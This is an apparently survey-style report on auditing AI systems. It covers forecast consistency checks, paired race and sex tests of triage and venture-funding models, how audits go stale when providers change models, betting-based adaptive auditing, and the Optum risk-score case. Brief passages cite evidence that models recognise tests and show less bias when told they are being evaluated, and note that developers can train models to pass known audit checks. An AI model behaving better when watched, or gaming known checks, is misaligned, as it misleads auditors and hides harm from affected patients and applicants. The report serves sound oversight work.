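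Accuracy further complicates the comparison. Two correct answers to a factual question always agree, so a model will tend to look more consistent in the languages in which it is most accurate. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) deals with this by grouping pairs of answers according to whether both, one or neither is right, and comparing consistency within each group. The last group is the most informative because two wrong answers can either agree or differ. A model can be "simply consistently wrong", as *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of knowledge in 31 languages, points out.

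### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question never contradicts itself on negation or rewording, but its forecasts are useless. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

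Among real models, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between Brier scores and violations of a conditional probability check on website questions, and 0.71 on news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on news questions the models that failed more often were, if anything, slightly more accurate. For all ten checks together, they were 0.62 and 0.49. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, also correlated with Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, which suggests that much of the relationship exists because better models do better at most things.

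Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship between consistency and accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across their 15 models. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would improve both measures. But all the Brier scores were between 0.197 and 0.216, so no model can have memorized many of the outcomes. Consistency also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in consistency and 32 in accuracy. An internal team choosing between two versions of a model may therefore need far fewer questions to detect a difference with a consistency check than with an accuracy test.

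Consistency and accuracy do not always go together. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, DeepSeek-R1's probabilities for exclusive outcomes added up correctly in 99.6% of events, the highest share of any model, yet it had the worst Brier score, 0.303 against 0.187 for the market. Fluri and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess better than any human, sometimes gave very different evaluations to a position and its mirror image. Models from 2025 were almost perfectly consistent when they saw all the outcomes together, but professional forecasters were still beating individual bots in May 2026, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

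Making a model more consistent on one check doesn't reliably make it more accurate or more consistent on other checks. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove sure gains from betting against them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used in the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

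Yuan and colleagues provide the most direct test with a recent model, GPT-5.1. Changing its forecasts by the smallest amount that removed every contradiction improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking the model to reconcile the forecasts itself also removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.

They had more success by training a smaller model to revise the forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning on all the related questions. Rewarding the model for both accuracy and consistency improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82% to 90%. Without the consistency reward, the Brier score improved about as much, by 9.7%, but violations fell by only about half or less.

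*Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several other studies in which training made models' probabilities more consistent. A developer can therefore train a model to pass the checks an auditor plans to use. An internal audit team should keep some of its checks secret from the developers and compare the model's forecasts with actual outcomes as they become known.

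## Changing one detail about a patient or founder

In a paired test, the auditor changes one detail of an input, such as a patient's race, and runs the system on both versions. If the detail should make no difference and the outputs differ, the outputs contradict each other. If the differences mostly favour one group, the system also has a subgroup gap. The test relies on a judgement about what should matter, whereas logic alone requires a forecast and its negation to add up to 100%.

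As with forecasts, the auditor doesn't need to know the right answer. They also don't need to adjust for the mix of cases, because both versions describe the same person, whereas a hiring tool's impact ratio compares different applicants.

Social scientists developed the method to study people. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts with fictitious résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced a similar check for software, a program called Themis that generates inputs to test whether changing a trait such as race changes a system's output. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied the idea to language software as the "invariance test", in which an irrelevant change, such as a typo or a different place name, should not change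 the output.

Results from one task may not carry over to another. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked models including GPT-4 for advice about named people, and names associated with Black women fared worst. But in an experiment described in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, which used about 361,000 fictitious résumés, leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men.

### Teams of models that triage patients

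Some developers now have a team of several language models discuss a case before deciding, hoping the models will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. They took 120 real cases from an American emergency department and changed only the patient's stated race, so that "a 47-year-old White male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". The teams rated each patient's urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

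Each team had five copies of one model. The members first rated the patient separately, then revised their ratings twice after reading those of their colleagues. A final call to the same model turned the five ratings into one decision. The researchers tried five models (Qwen3, Mistral, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama) in four team structures, which makes 20 combinations:

- **Shared pool:** every member reads the other four.
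- **Ring:** each member reads two neighbours.
- **Chain:** each member reads only the one before it.
- **Hub:** one member reads the other four, who read only the hub.

They ran each combination three times on all 120 cases. In 57 of the 60 runs, the team rated the Black versions as more urgent on average than the White versions, and in the other three the averages were equal.

The gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level, averaged over each combination's three runs. With Qwen3 in a shared pool, for example, the three runs produced 360 pairs of decisions. The Black version was more urgent in 23 pairs, the White version in 6, and the other 331 pairs matched. The gap was (23 − 6)/360 = 0.047 of a level.

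Pairs that match say nothing about direction, so a simple test uses only the others. If *b* pairs favour one group and *c* favour the other, then

z = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*).

The z value is 17/√29 = 3.2, well above the usual cutoff of 1.96. But each patient appears three times. If every difference recurred in all three runs, only a third of the differences would be independent, and z would fall to 1.8. The 57 runs are not independent either, because they all use the same 120 patients. Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and relied on the consistent direction across models.

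*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a larger study that supports that direction. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than they did the reference group.

### What checks on the members missed

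One of the 120 patients had a fever two days after a procedure and a history of sudden cardiac arrest. In one run, all five copies of Qwen3 gave the White version a 3. Three gave the Black version a 2, and the two that gave it a 3 switched to 2 after reading the other copies' ratings. The team's final decision was a unanimous 3 for the White version and a unanimous 2 for the Black version. A reviewer who read only one of the two records would see all five copies agreeing on a defensible rating.

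Neither reading the members' reasoning nor comparing their accuracy by race would have revealed the problem. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with written explanations, none of the 1,983 explanations behind differing decisions mentioned race. In the 60 cases with a recorded hospital rating, each model's average error differed between the Black and White versions by at most 0.034 of a level. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the hospital had, so rating the Black version as more urgent often brought it slightly closer to the hospital's rating.

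However, a paired test on a single member would have revealed the race gap, because the members' first answers already favoured the Black version in all 20 combinations. The paper's warning about audits of individual models therefore applies to audits that use one version of each patient, but much less to paired audits.

The single-member test cannot measure the size of the team's gap. Wang and colleagues report that every model had at least one structure in which the gap did not shrink after discussion. Some of this is probably chance. Members give their first answers before any discussion, so the structure cannot affect those answers, yet Mistral's gap in them ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four structures. Its final gaps varied less, from 0.019 to 0.069. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the gap was 0.044 both before and after discussion. Discussion did not remove the bias, but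 there is little evidence that it generally made the bias worse.

A paired test on one member would have completely missed only one result, which concerns sex. Qwen3 showed no sex gap when it worked alone, and neither did the final decisions of its hub team. During the first round of discussion, though, recommendations for scans shifted in ten cases, each time in favour of the male version. Wang and colleagues selected those ten cases because they had shifted, and call the result exploratory. The shift matters mainly if someone acts on the discussion before the team reaches a decision.

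Testing the whole team also shows whether a repair works. Removing race from the input to the final step barely changed the gap, because the five ratings already reflected it. Telling every member to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Removing race from everything the team reads closes the gap because the two versions become identical. In the shared-pool teams, it left accuracy about the same. This repair works only if nothing else in the record reveals the patient's race.

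### Start-up founders

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a paired test over 13 months. Models from five providers played a venture capitalist deciding whether to fund a start-up and how many euros to invest. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names signalled the founder's sex and one of six origins. Three universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology).

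| Round | Models | Pitches | Calls to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 1 | 21,600 |
| September 2026 | 6 | 1 | 32,400 |
| October 2026 | 6 | 6 | 194,400 |
| Total | | | 248,400 |

The original pitch, for a language-learning tool, went through 16 runs. In every run, founders from elite universities received more money than other founders, and women received more than men. The elite-university gap ranged from 0.17 to 0.88 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the amounts vary), and the gap in favour of women from 0.07 to 0.54. For GPT-4.1 in September 2025, the elite-university gap was about €17,000 on an average investment of €121,000. Across all six pitches in October 2026, the elite-university gap was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

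GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four original models still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts.

| GPT-4.1's gap, in standard deviations | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
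| Chinese over US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Facchini tested these and four other gaps together and found that the pattern had changed over the year (*p* = 0.005). When the analysis treated each name as one unit, no single gap changed significantly after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that any particular gap stayed the same, because with 36 names the test could reliably detect a change in the elite gap only if it was at least 0.18, almost twice the change observed. Adding names would improve the test's ability to detect smaller changes more than adding calls would.

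GPT-4.1 showed no detectable change between September and October 2026, which suggests that the change over the year was more than ordinary variation. But Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, and some models' results vary a lot in a short time. GPT-5.6 Sol's elite gap was 0.27 in the first half of one run and 0.42 in the second. The 2025 records also do not confirm which model answered, so the study cannot show whether OpenAI changed how it ran GPT-4.1 or replaced it.

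### How long an audit stays valid

Under New York's hiring law, a bias audit is valid for a year. Two of Facchini's four original models were shut down within a year, and the hosting service withdrew a third model. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. An audit of any of these would have described a model that users could no longer count on being able to use.

A model's successor may show a similar bias on a different measure. DeepSeek's 2025 model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and, among those it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. In its 2026 successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points while the gap in amounts shrank to €9,000, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

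Providers do not always give customers time to repeat an audit. Their stated notice periods for retiring a model range from none to six months. Facchini could compare the stated policy with the actual notice in two cases, and in both the provider gave three months instead of six. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the switch in a changelog, but the model's responses did not show it.

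Facchini therefore recommends repeating an audit when the model changes instead of on a fixed date. Organisations should request a fixed version, log which model answers each request, and test again when a model's retirement is announced or requests are redirected to another model. A team of models needs retesting whenever any member changes, because the team's gap cannot be predicted from the members alone.

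This would still miss unannounced changes, because providers can alter safety filters or computing infrastructure without renaming a model. Claude Fable 5.1's elite gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name and settings, though Facchini had only one repeat and could not rule out noise. An internal team should also rerun a fixed set of pairs regularly, keeping the exact prompts so that it can tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

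### Changing only one detail

A paired test can mislead if the two versions differ in more than the chosen detail. In *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate the triage ratings in hospital records from Bordeaux. They had a second model rewrite the records with the patient's sex reversed. Two people checked 750 rewritten records from Bordeaux and Boston. They judged none a failure, but disagreed about whether the change was complete in eight.

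In Bordeaux, when the researchers reversed everything about the patient's sex, the female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent rating. When they left out the written notes and changed only the sex field, ratings became less urgent by a net 3.8 points, whether the change was from male to female or female to male. A consistent bias against one sex would have moved ratings in opposite directions for the two changes, so an auditor who tested only the change from male to female would have mistaken this shift for bias against women.

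Random variation can also look like bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) changed the sex and first name in 9,346 emergency cases. It treated different ratings in more than 5% of pairs as a sign of systematic sensitivity to gender, and all five models exceeded that threshold. Another condition removed name, age and sex from both versions, which should have made each pair identical.

| Model | Ratings differ, sex and name changed | Ratings differ, details removed | Woman rated less urgent ÷ man rated less urgent, sex and name changed |
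|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The last three models gave different ratings about as often, or more often, when nothing distinguished the patients. Much of their apparent sensitivity to sex could therefore be random. The comparison is imperfect because removing the patient's age may also make a case harder to rate. Submitting each original record twice would be a better control, but Young and Matthews did this only with Gemini 3 Flash on a sample of records, and 2 of 499 ratings changed.

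The direction of the differences is more informative than their frequency, because random variation should favour men and women equally. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. With the details removed, the ratio fell to 1.00. When Young and Matthews changed only the name, to another typical of the same sex and race, DeepSeek's ratings differed in 9.9% of pairs, but the ratio was 1.02. If an audit reported only the share of differing pairs, a harmless change of name would look almost as serious as a change of sex.

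The same name change altered 18.5% of Gemini's ratings. But Young and Matthews ran the records with changed names through a different hosting service from the originals, so the two versions differed in host as well as name.

### Tests and real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can often recognise when they are being tested. If recognising a test makes them behave better, an audit will underestimate their bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined how models' own values influence their answers, and found that adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias. The study did not measure demographic bias, however, and the note may have worked as a hint to be careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that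 reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

Test prompts often leave out details that real ones contain. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that instructions against bias could remove gaps from simple hiring tests, but failed once the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. The form of the question can also affect the result. According to CUHK Business School, ChatGPT favoured start-up pitches with a more stereotypically masculine style when researchers asked it to calculate an investment score instead of ranking ideas.

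An internal team can avoid much of this difficulty by copying real requests, changing one detail and running both versions through the system its customers use. It should then compare the decision that affects people. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, GPT evaluated identical start-up pitches under different founders' names. It avoided ranking founders from underrepresented minorities last, but this would not help them if only the winner was funded, because GPT did not make them more likely to win.

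### When the detail carries information

A paired test shows that race or sex affected a rating, but not that the effect was wrong. A young woman with lower abdominal pain may need more urgent care than a man with the same symptoms because she could have an ectopic pregnancy, which is life-threatening. Young and Matthews excluded 22 explicitly sex-linked cases from their paired comparisons but kept other abdominal complaints. In those cases, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent 2.4 times as often as it did the male version, so the risk of ectopic pregnancy cannot explain the gap.

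The results for chest pain are harder to interpret. DeepSeek gave the woman a less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Heart attacks are more common among men of the same age, which might justify some difference. But Young and Matthews also cite evidence that women under 50 who reach hospital with a heart attack are more than twice as likely to die there as men of the same age. A good triage rating should reflect both how likely a heart attack is and how dangerous it would be.

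*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness research has focused too much on treating groups identically. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that forcing models to treat groups identically can cause serious factual errors. An auditor should therefore record why a detail ought to be irrelevant before running the test. Otherwise, the auditor could find a reason to dismiss any difference afterwards.

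The ratings that hospital staff gave at the time cannot settle whether a model is wrong, because the staff may have made mistakes. Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, studied 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments. Black patients tended to receive less urgent triage ratings than White patients, but doctors then evaluated them more intensively for the same main symptoms. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of receiving too low a priority. A model that matched these ratings perfectly would repeat any such mistakes. A model that moved Black patients up might correct some of them, but it would also move Black patients whose ratings were not too low ahead of others who were just as ill.

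Experienced clinicians could provide better evidence by rating the same records without knowing the patient's race. An auditor could show the patient's sex to some clinicians and hide it from others to see whether they consider it relevant to that complaint. Guerra-Adames and colleagues also suggest reviewing full medical charts and checking what happened to the patients. For instance, an auditor could have the model rate real patients with race removed from their records, then compare the shares of Black and White patients with the same rating who soon needed intensive care. If the shares were equal, knowing race would not improve the rating by this measure, and a model that used it would be making an error. If a larger share of Black patients needed intensive care, the records would be missing something that race partly predicts.

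This would take far more than 120 patients. The formula used for the face searches gives about 3,800 patients in each group to detect a difference between 10% and 12% with 80% power.

Outcome data can also miss small effects. Young and Matthews found that men and women given the same rating by DeepSeek were admitted to hospital at almost equal rates, within 1.3 percentage points at every level. But changing a patient's sex and name produced a net shift in only about 4% of DeepSeek's ratings, too few to alter those rates much. Admission is also a human decision, and good early treatment can prevent the outcome that would have justified an urgent rating. Clinicians would still need to review each pair that received different ratings, starting with those where a delay could be fatal.

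## Searching for breakdowns with few test cases

Most experts who could grade an AI system's work, such as clinicians reviewing triage ratings, have little time to do it. Auditors therefore often use only 10 to 50 test cases and choose each one after seeing the results so far. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. If the model overlooks one patient's homelessness, an auditor may try another note about housing, then a third, and stop once the problem looks clear.

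Adaptive testing, in which auditors use earlier results to choose the next test cases, makes good use of scarce grading time but violates the assumptions of ordinary significance tests. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed a test that stays valid when auditors choose cases this way.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

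An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% false alarm rate only if the auditor runs it once, on a number of cases fixed in advance. If the auditor repeats the test as data come in and stops at the first significant result, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. The rate rises to 14.2% with five equally spaced looks at the data and 37.4% with 100, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, point out that someone who never stops looking will typically get a false alarm eventually.

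Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes the simple remedy McPherson gave them. Ten looks at the data raise the false alarm rate from 5% to nearly 20%, but requiring a *p*-value below 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. But the researchers must plan the number and timing of the looks beforehand, which an auditor who follows up hunches can't do.

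Choosing the cases also limits what the auditor can conclude. If the model fails on 10 of 20 notes that the auditor picked because they looked risky, the auditor can't conclude that it fails on half of all notes. The auditor therefore needs a claim that they can test by deliberately searching for failures.

### Two claims to test

Zhou and colleagues define a breakdown as a subgroup that makes up at least a minimum share of cases (5% in their experiments) and has an average score below a required level. They then test two claims:

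- **No breakdown exists.** Every subgroup of at least the minimum size meets the required level. If the auditor can reject this claim, the system fails the audit.
- **The search will succeed.** By a set point, such as the 40th case, this auditor's search will have settled on a breakdown. If the auditor can reject this claim, the system passes.

An audit that rejects neither claim is inconclusive. Both claims are false when a breakdown exists but the search misses it, so the test can then pass a faulty system without a statistical error.

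The definition of a breakdown is also too broad if taken literally, because any set of inputs can count as a subgroup. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same note and gets 11 of 1,000 notes wrong. Those 11 notes and any 39 others make up 5% of the total, and the model is right on only 78% of them. If the required level is 80%, the model has a breakdown even though its overall accuracy is 98.9%. Auditors should therefore count only subgroups they can describe without knowing the grades, such as notes about housing.

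### Testing by betting

The auditor tests the claim that no breakdown exists by betting imaginary money against it. Glenn Shafer set out this approach in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), where the bettor's winnings measure the evidence against a claim.

The auditor starts with one unit. Before each case, they choose a subgroup, draw a case from it at random and stake everything on the system doing worse than required. The grade then multiplies the stake by

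(probability of this grade if the auditor is right) ÷ (probability of this grade at the required level).

Suppose the required success rate is 0.8 and the auditor bets that the true rate is 0.6. A failure has a probability of 0.4 if the true rate is 0.6 and 0.2 if it is 0.8, so each failure doubles the stake. Each success multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor reports a breakdown when the stake reaches 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Starting from a stake of 1, four straight failures bring it to 16, and a fifth brings it to 32.

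The table compares this rule with an ordinary one-sided test that looks at the results only once.

| Cases graded | Failures expected at the required level | Failures needed, one look | Failures needed, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 40 | 8 | 13 | 15 |

The freedom to check after every case costs the auditor only one or two extra failures in these examples.

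The number of cases needed depends heavily on the subgroup's true success rate. At 40%, the stake reaches 20 after about 10 cases on average. At 60% it takes about 29, and at 70% more than 450. At 75% the subgroup is still below the required level, but the stake tends to shrink because the auditor bet on a much worse rate. An auditor who cares about small shortfalls should bet on a rate closer to 80%, but large failures would then take more cases to prove.

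### Why the auditor can stop at any time

If the system succeeds exactly 80% of the time in the chosen subgroup, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1,

so the auditor breaks even on average. If the system does better than that, the auditor loses money on average. When no breakdown exists, this is true of every subgroup the auditor could choose, so switching between them in response to earlier results doesn't help.

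Suppose the auditor plans to stop when the stake reaches 20 units. The average final stake can't exceed the one unit they started with, and it must be at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20. So that chance is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor continues. Stopping sooner for another reason, such as running out of money for graders, can't raise that chance. Statisticians call this result Ville's inequality.

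The real false alarm rate can be well below the limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an example of a test with a 5% limit and an actual rate of 3.2%. The rate is lower partly because the stake often jumps past 20, as it did when it went from 16 to 32.

Stopping early can still save a lot of work. Ramdas and Wang simulated tests of whether a coin was fair or landed heads 60% of the time. An ordinary test with 5% error rates needed 280 flips. A sequential test that reported bias at 20 and stopped without reporting bias at 0.05 needed about 139 flips on average, with similar error rates.

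The guarantee requires the auditor to draw cases at random from the chosen subgroup. Suppose the model is right on 80% of housing notes but only 30% of the few that use unusual abbreviations. An auditor who bets against "housing notes" but picks only those few has an average multiplier of 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.625, and will soon report a breakdown that may not exist. Many people who test language models write difficult cases by hand, so this test does not apply to the failures they find unless they can define a subgroup and sample from it.

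### Recovering from a slow start

The stake will fall at first if the auditor doesn't yet know where to look. If the first ten cases produce eight successes and two failures, it falls to 0.4, and five straight failures after that raise it only to 12.8. Resetting the stake to 1 would be cheating, because the auditor could keep discarding bad runs until a good one came along.

However, the auditor can divide the money before starting. They might start betting half at the first case and the other half at the eleventh. After the same 15 cases, the total would be 0.5 × 12.8 + 0.5 × 32 = 22.4, enough to report a breakdown. Zhou and colleagues spread the money over many possible starting points, since nobody knows when a search will begin to succeed. They also replace the fixed guess of 0.6 with an estimate that they update after each grade. Versions of the test with both changes found breakdowns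 most often.

### How well the method worked

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on 448 difficult science questions, simulating which ones a model would get right. The required success rate was 85%. In three settings they lowered the success rate in chemistry, to 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, and in a fourth there was no breakdown. They ran 100 simulated audits of each kind, with up to 250 graded questions in each, and compared several ways of searching:

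- **Stratified:** sample equally from each known category.
- **Pre-learned:** use 30 extra graded questions to predict where the model fails, then keep to that prediction.
- **Adaptive:** predict failures from the text of the questions and update the prediction after every grade. The search concentrates on the 5% of questions with the worst predictions, or explores if no such group seems to fall below the required level.
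- **Oracle:** know the failing subgroup from the start.

The adaptive search found breakdowns far more often than the stratified and pre-learned ones. The oracle did best and sometimes needed only 15 to 25 questions. None of the methods reported a breakdown when there wasn't one. By the 3/*n* rule used for the face searches, 100 audits without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which is within the 5% limit.

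The second test used a real language model pipeline that extracts social information from clinical notes at an urban medical centre. Experts had already graded 2,268 items of its output, covering 81 notes in 28 categories. The pipeline agreed with them on 88% of items overall, but on only 58% when identifying high-priority patients and 68% when listing patients' contacts. With the required level set at 83%, the adaptive search learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the items' categories. Only a search given some of the weak categories in advance needed fewer grades.

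These breakdowns were large, which made them easier to find. Chemistry made up 42% of the science questions, and 11 of the 28 clinical categories, or 39% of the items, fell below the required level. In the worst chemistry setting, the model's overall success rate could not have exceeded 75% even if it had answered every other question correctly, so a plain average would have revealed the problem. A third test, on bird photographs, had its lowest accuracy in 18 of 200 species and showed similar trends. Even so, an auditor should not expect 20 cases to be enough unless the failures are severe and they already have a good idea of where to look.

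### What a failed audit shows

Evidence that a breakdown exists does not depend on how good the search is. The same 5% limit on false alarms applies whether the search is guided by a guess, an expert's hunch or a sophisticated algorithm.

The result may not show where the breakdown is, though. If the auditor bet against housing notes and then against notes about patients' contacts, a final stake of 20 shows that at least one of these subgroups is below the required level, but not necessarily which one. The failure rate among the graded cases will also tend to be too high, because the auditor stopped when failures had accumulated, so five failures in five cases do not mean the model always fails. The auditor should draw new cases from the suspected subgroup before telling engineers how serious the problem is.

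### What a pass shows

A pass takes longer because the auditor must first give the search a reasonable number of attempts to find a breakdown. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the set point, no valid test can do better than chance at rejecting the claim that the search succeeds, since the next attempt might still find a breakdown.

From then on, the auditor bets that the chosen subgroups meet the required level. With a required rate of 0.8 and a bet on 0.9, each success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and each failure halves it. Reaching 20 takes 26 straight successes, so an audit that begins this stage at the 40th case can't pass the system before the 65th, while proving a breakdown could take only five cases.

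Even then, a pass strictly shows only that at least one subgroup chosen after the set point met the required level. A quick pass may also mean that the search was poor. In the experiments, the stratified and pre-learned searches often passed systems that had breakdowns. The adaptive searches needed more cases to pass a sound system because they were better at finding its weakest areas.

A pass is evidence about the system as a whole only if the search would eventually settle on a breakdown whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two claims become opposites as the number of cases allowed for the search grows without limit. Several methods meet the condition, including random sampling combined with a model that learns where failures occur.

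Random testing can take many cases to find a breakdown. Suppose a breakdown covers 5% of cases and the system fails on 40% of those. Then only one random case in 50 will reveal it on average, and 40 random cases have a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including no such failure. The auditor would need about 150 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

An internal team can measure how well its search works by planting breakdowns in a copy of the system. It could make the copy give wrong answers to some housing notes, have someone who doesn't know about the change run the search, and record how often the search finds the problem. If the search had found nine out of ten planted breakdowns of the size the team worries about, finding none in the real system would be stronger evidence that it has none of that size.

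### Choosing the cases

A written checklist covers each kind of failure that the auditors foresaw. Its main disadvantage, as the poor results of the very similar stratified search show, is that most of the grading goes to categories where the system works well. A checklist is still useful for comparing versions of a system, because the auditor can run the same cases on each. It also ensures that someone checks groups that are too small or too important to leave to a search.

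In human-guided generation, a person suggests a weakness, a language model writes more cases like it, and the person decides which to pursue. This method can use knowledge that is missing from the system's past results. Searches that started with good information succeeded, which suggests that such knowledge is useful, but those searches were automated, and the researchers had given them the answer. Zhou and colleagues leave tests with human auditors to future work, so their results do not show how often an expert's hunches are right.

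Automated search can try many more cases. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from existing test questions and splits its search between new topics and small variations on questions the model got wrong. It favours lines of search that have produced many failures but also tries less explored ones. It uses web searches and code to establish the right answers, then groups the failures by kind of mistake.

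Between 71% and 90% of the questions ProbeLLM generated for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, produced errors, depending on the starting questions. For two earlier automated methods, the ranges were 38% to 67% and 35% to 46%. The failures ProbeLLM found were also more varied than those from existing tests. About 240 failures from existing tests formed 4 clusters, while a similar number from ProbeLLM formed 19. However, 37% of the failures ProbeLLM found did not fit any cluster, and the figure was 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Huang and colleagues did not compare ProbeLLM with checklists or human-guided generation.

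Each ProbeLLM question cost less than 10 cents, but the program works only on questions with answers that software can check, so experts still need to grade clinical notes. Using another AI model as a judge may not save them much time. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a finding that correcting a judge's grades with human ones saves at most half of the human grading if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates.

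The cheapest approach is probably to let people and software suggest possible breakdowns, and use expert grading only to confirm them. If ProbeLLM or a nurse flags that a model may mishandle notes about patients who live alone, the auditor can check that such notes make up at least 5% of the total, draw new ones at random and start betting with a fresh stake. The failures that led to the flag should not count towards the 20.

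## Deciding what to do about a subgroup gap

Once an auditor has confirmed a gap on new cases, someone has to decide whether to repair the system, limit its use or withdraw it. The organisations in the earlier cases decided differently partly because they asked different questions. Pymetrics asked whether a ratio was high enough, police chiefs asked how many leads they were losing, and Amsterdam asked whether it could rule out discrimination. A fuller assessment would cover whether the system predicts the right thing, whether the gap is real, whether it matters to the people affected, what would happen without the system, and whether anyone can repair it. It makes sense to start with what the system predicts, because a system that predicts the wrong thing can pass every comparison of error rates.

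### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses help such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital to study a score made by the company Optum. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the program, and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

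Optum had trained the score to predict how much a patient would cost in the following year, and it did this nearly equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Less is spent on Black patients' care for the same level of illness, about $1,801 a year less at this hospital, so an accurate prediction of cost understates their need. An auditor who compared the score only with the outcome it was trained to predict would have found almost no gap.

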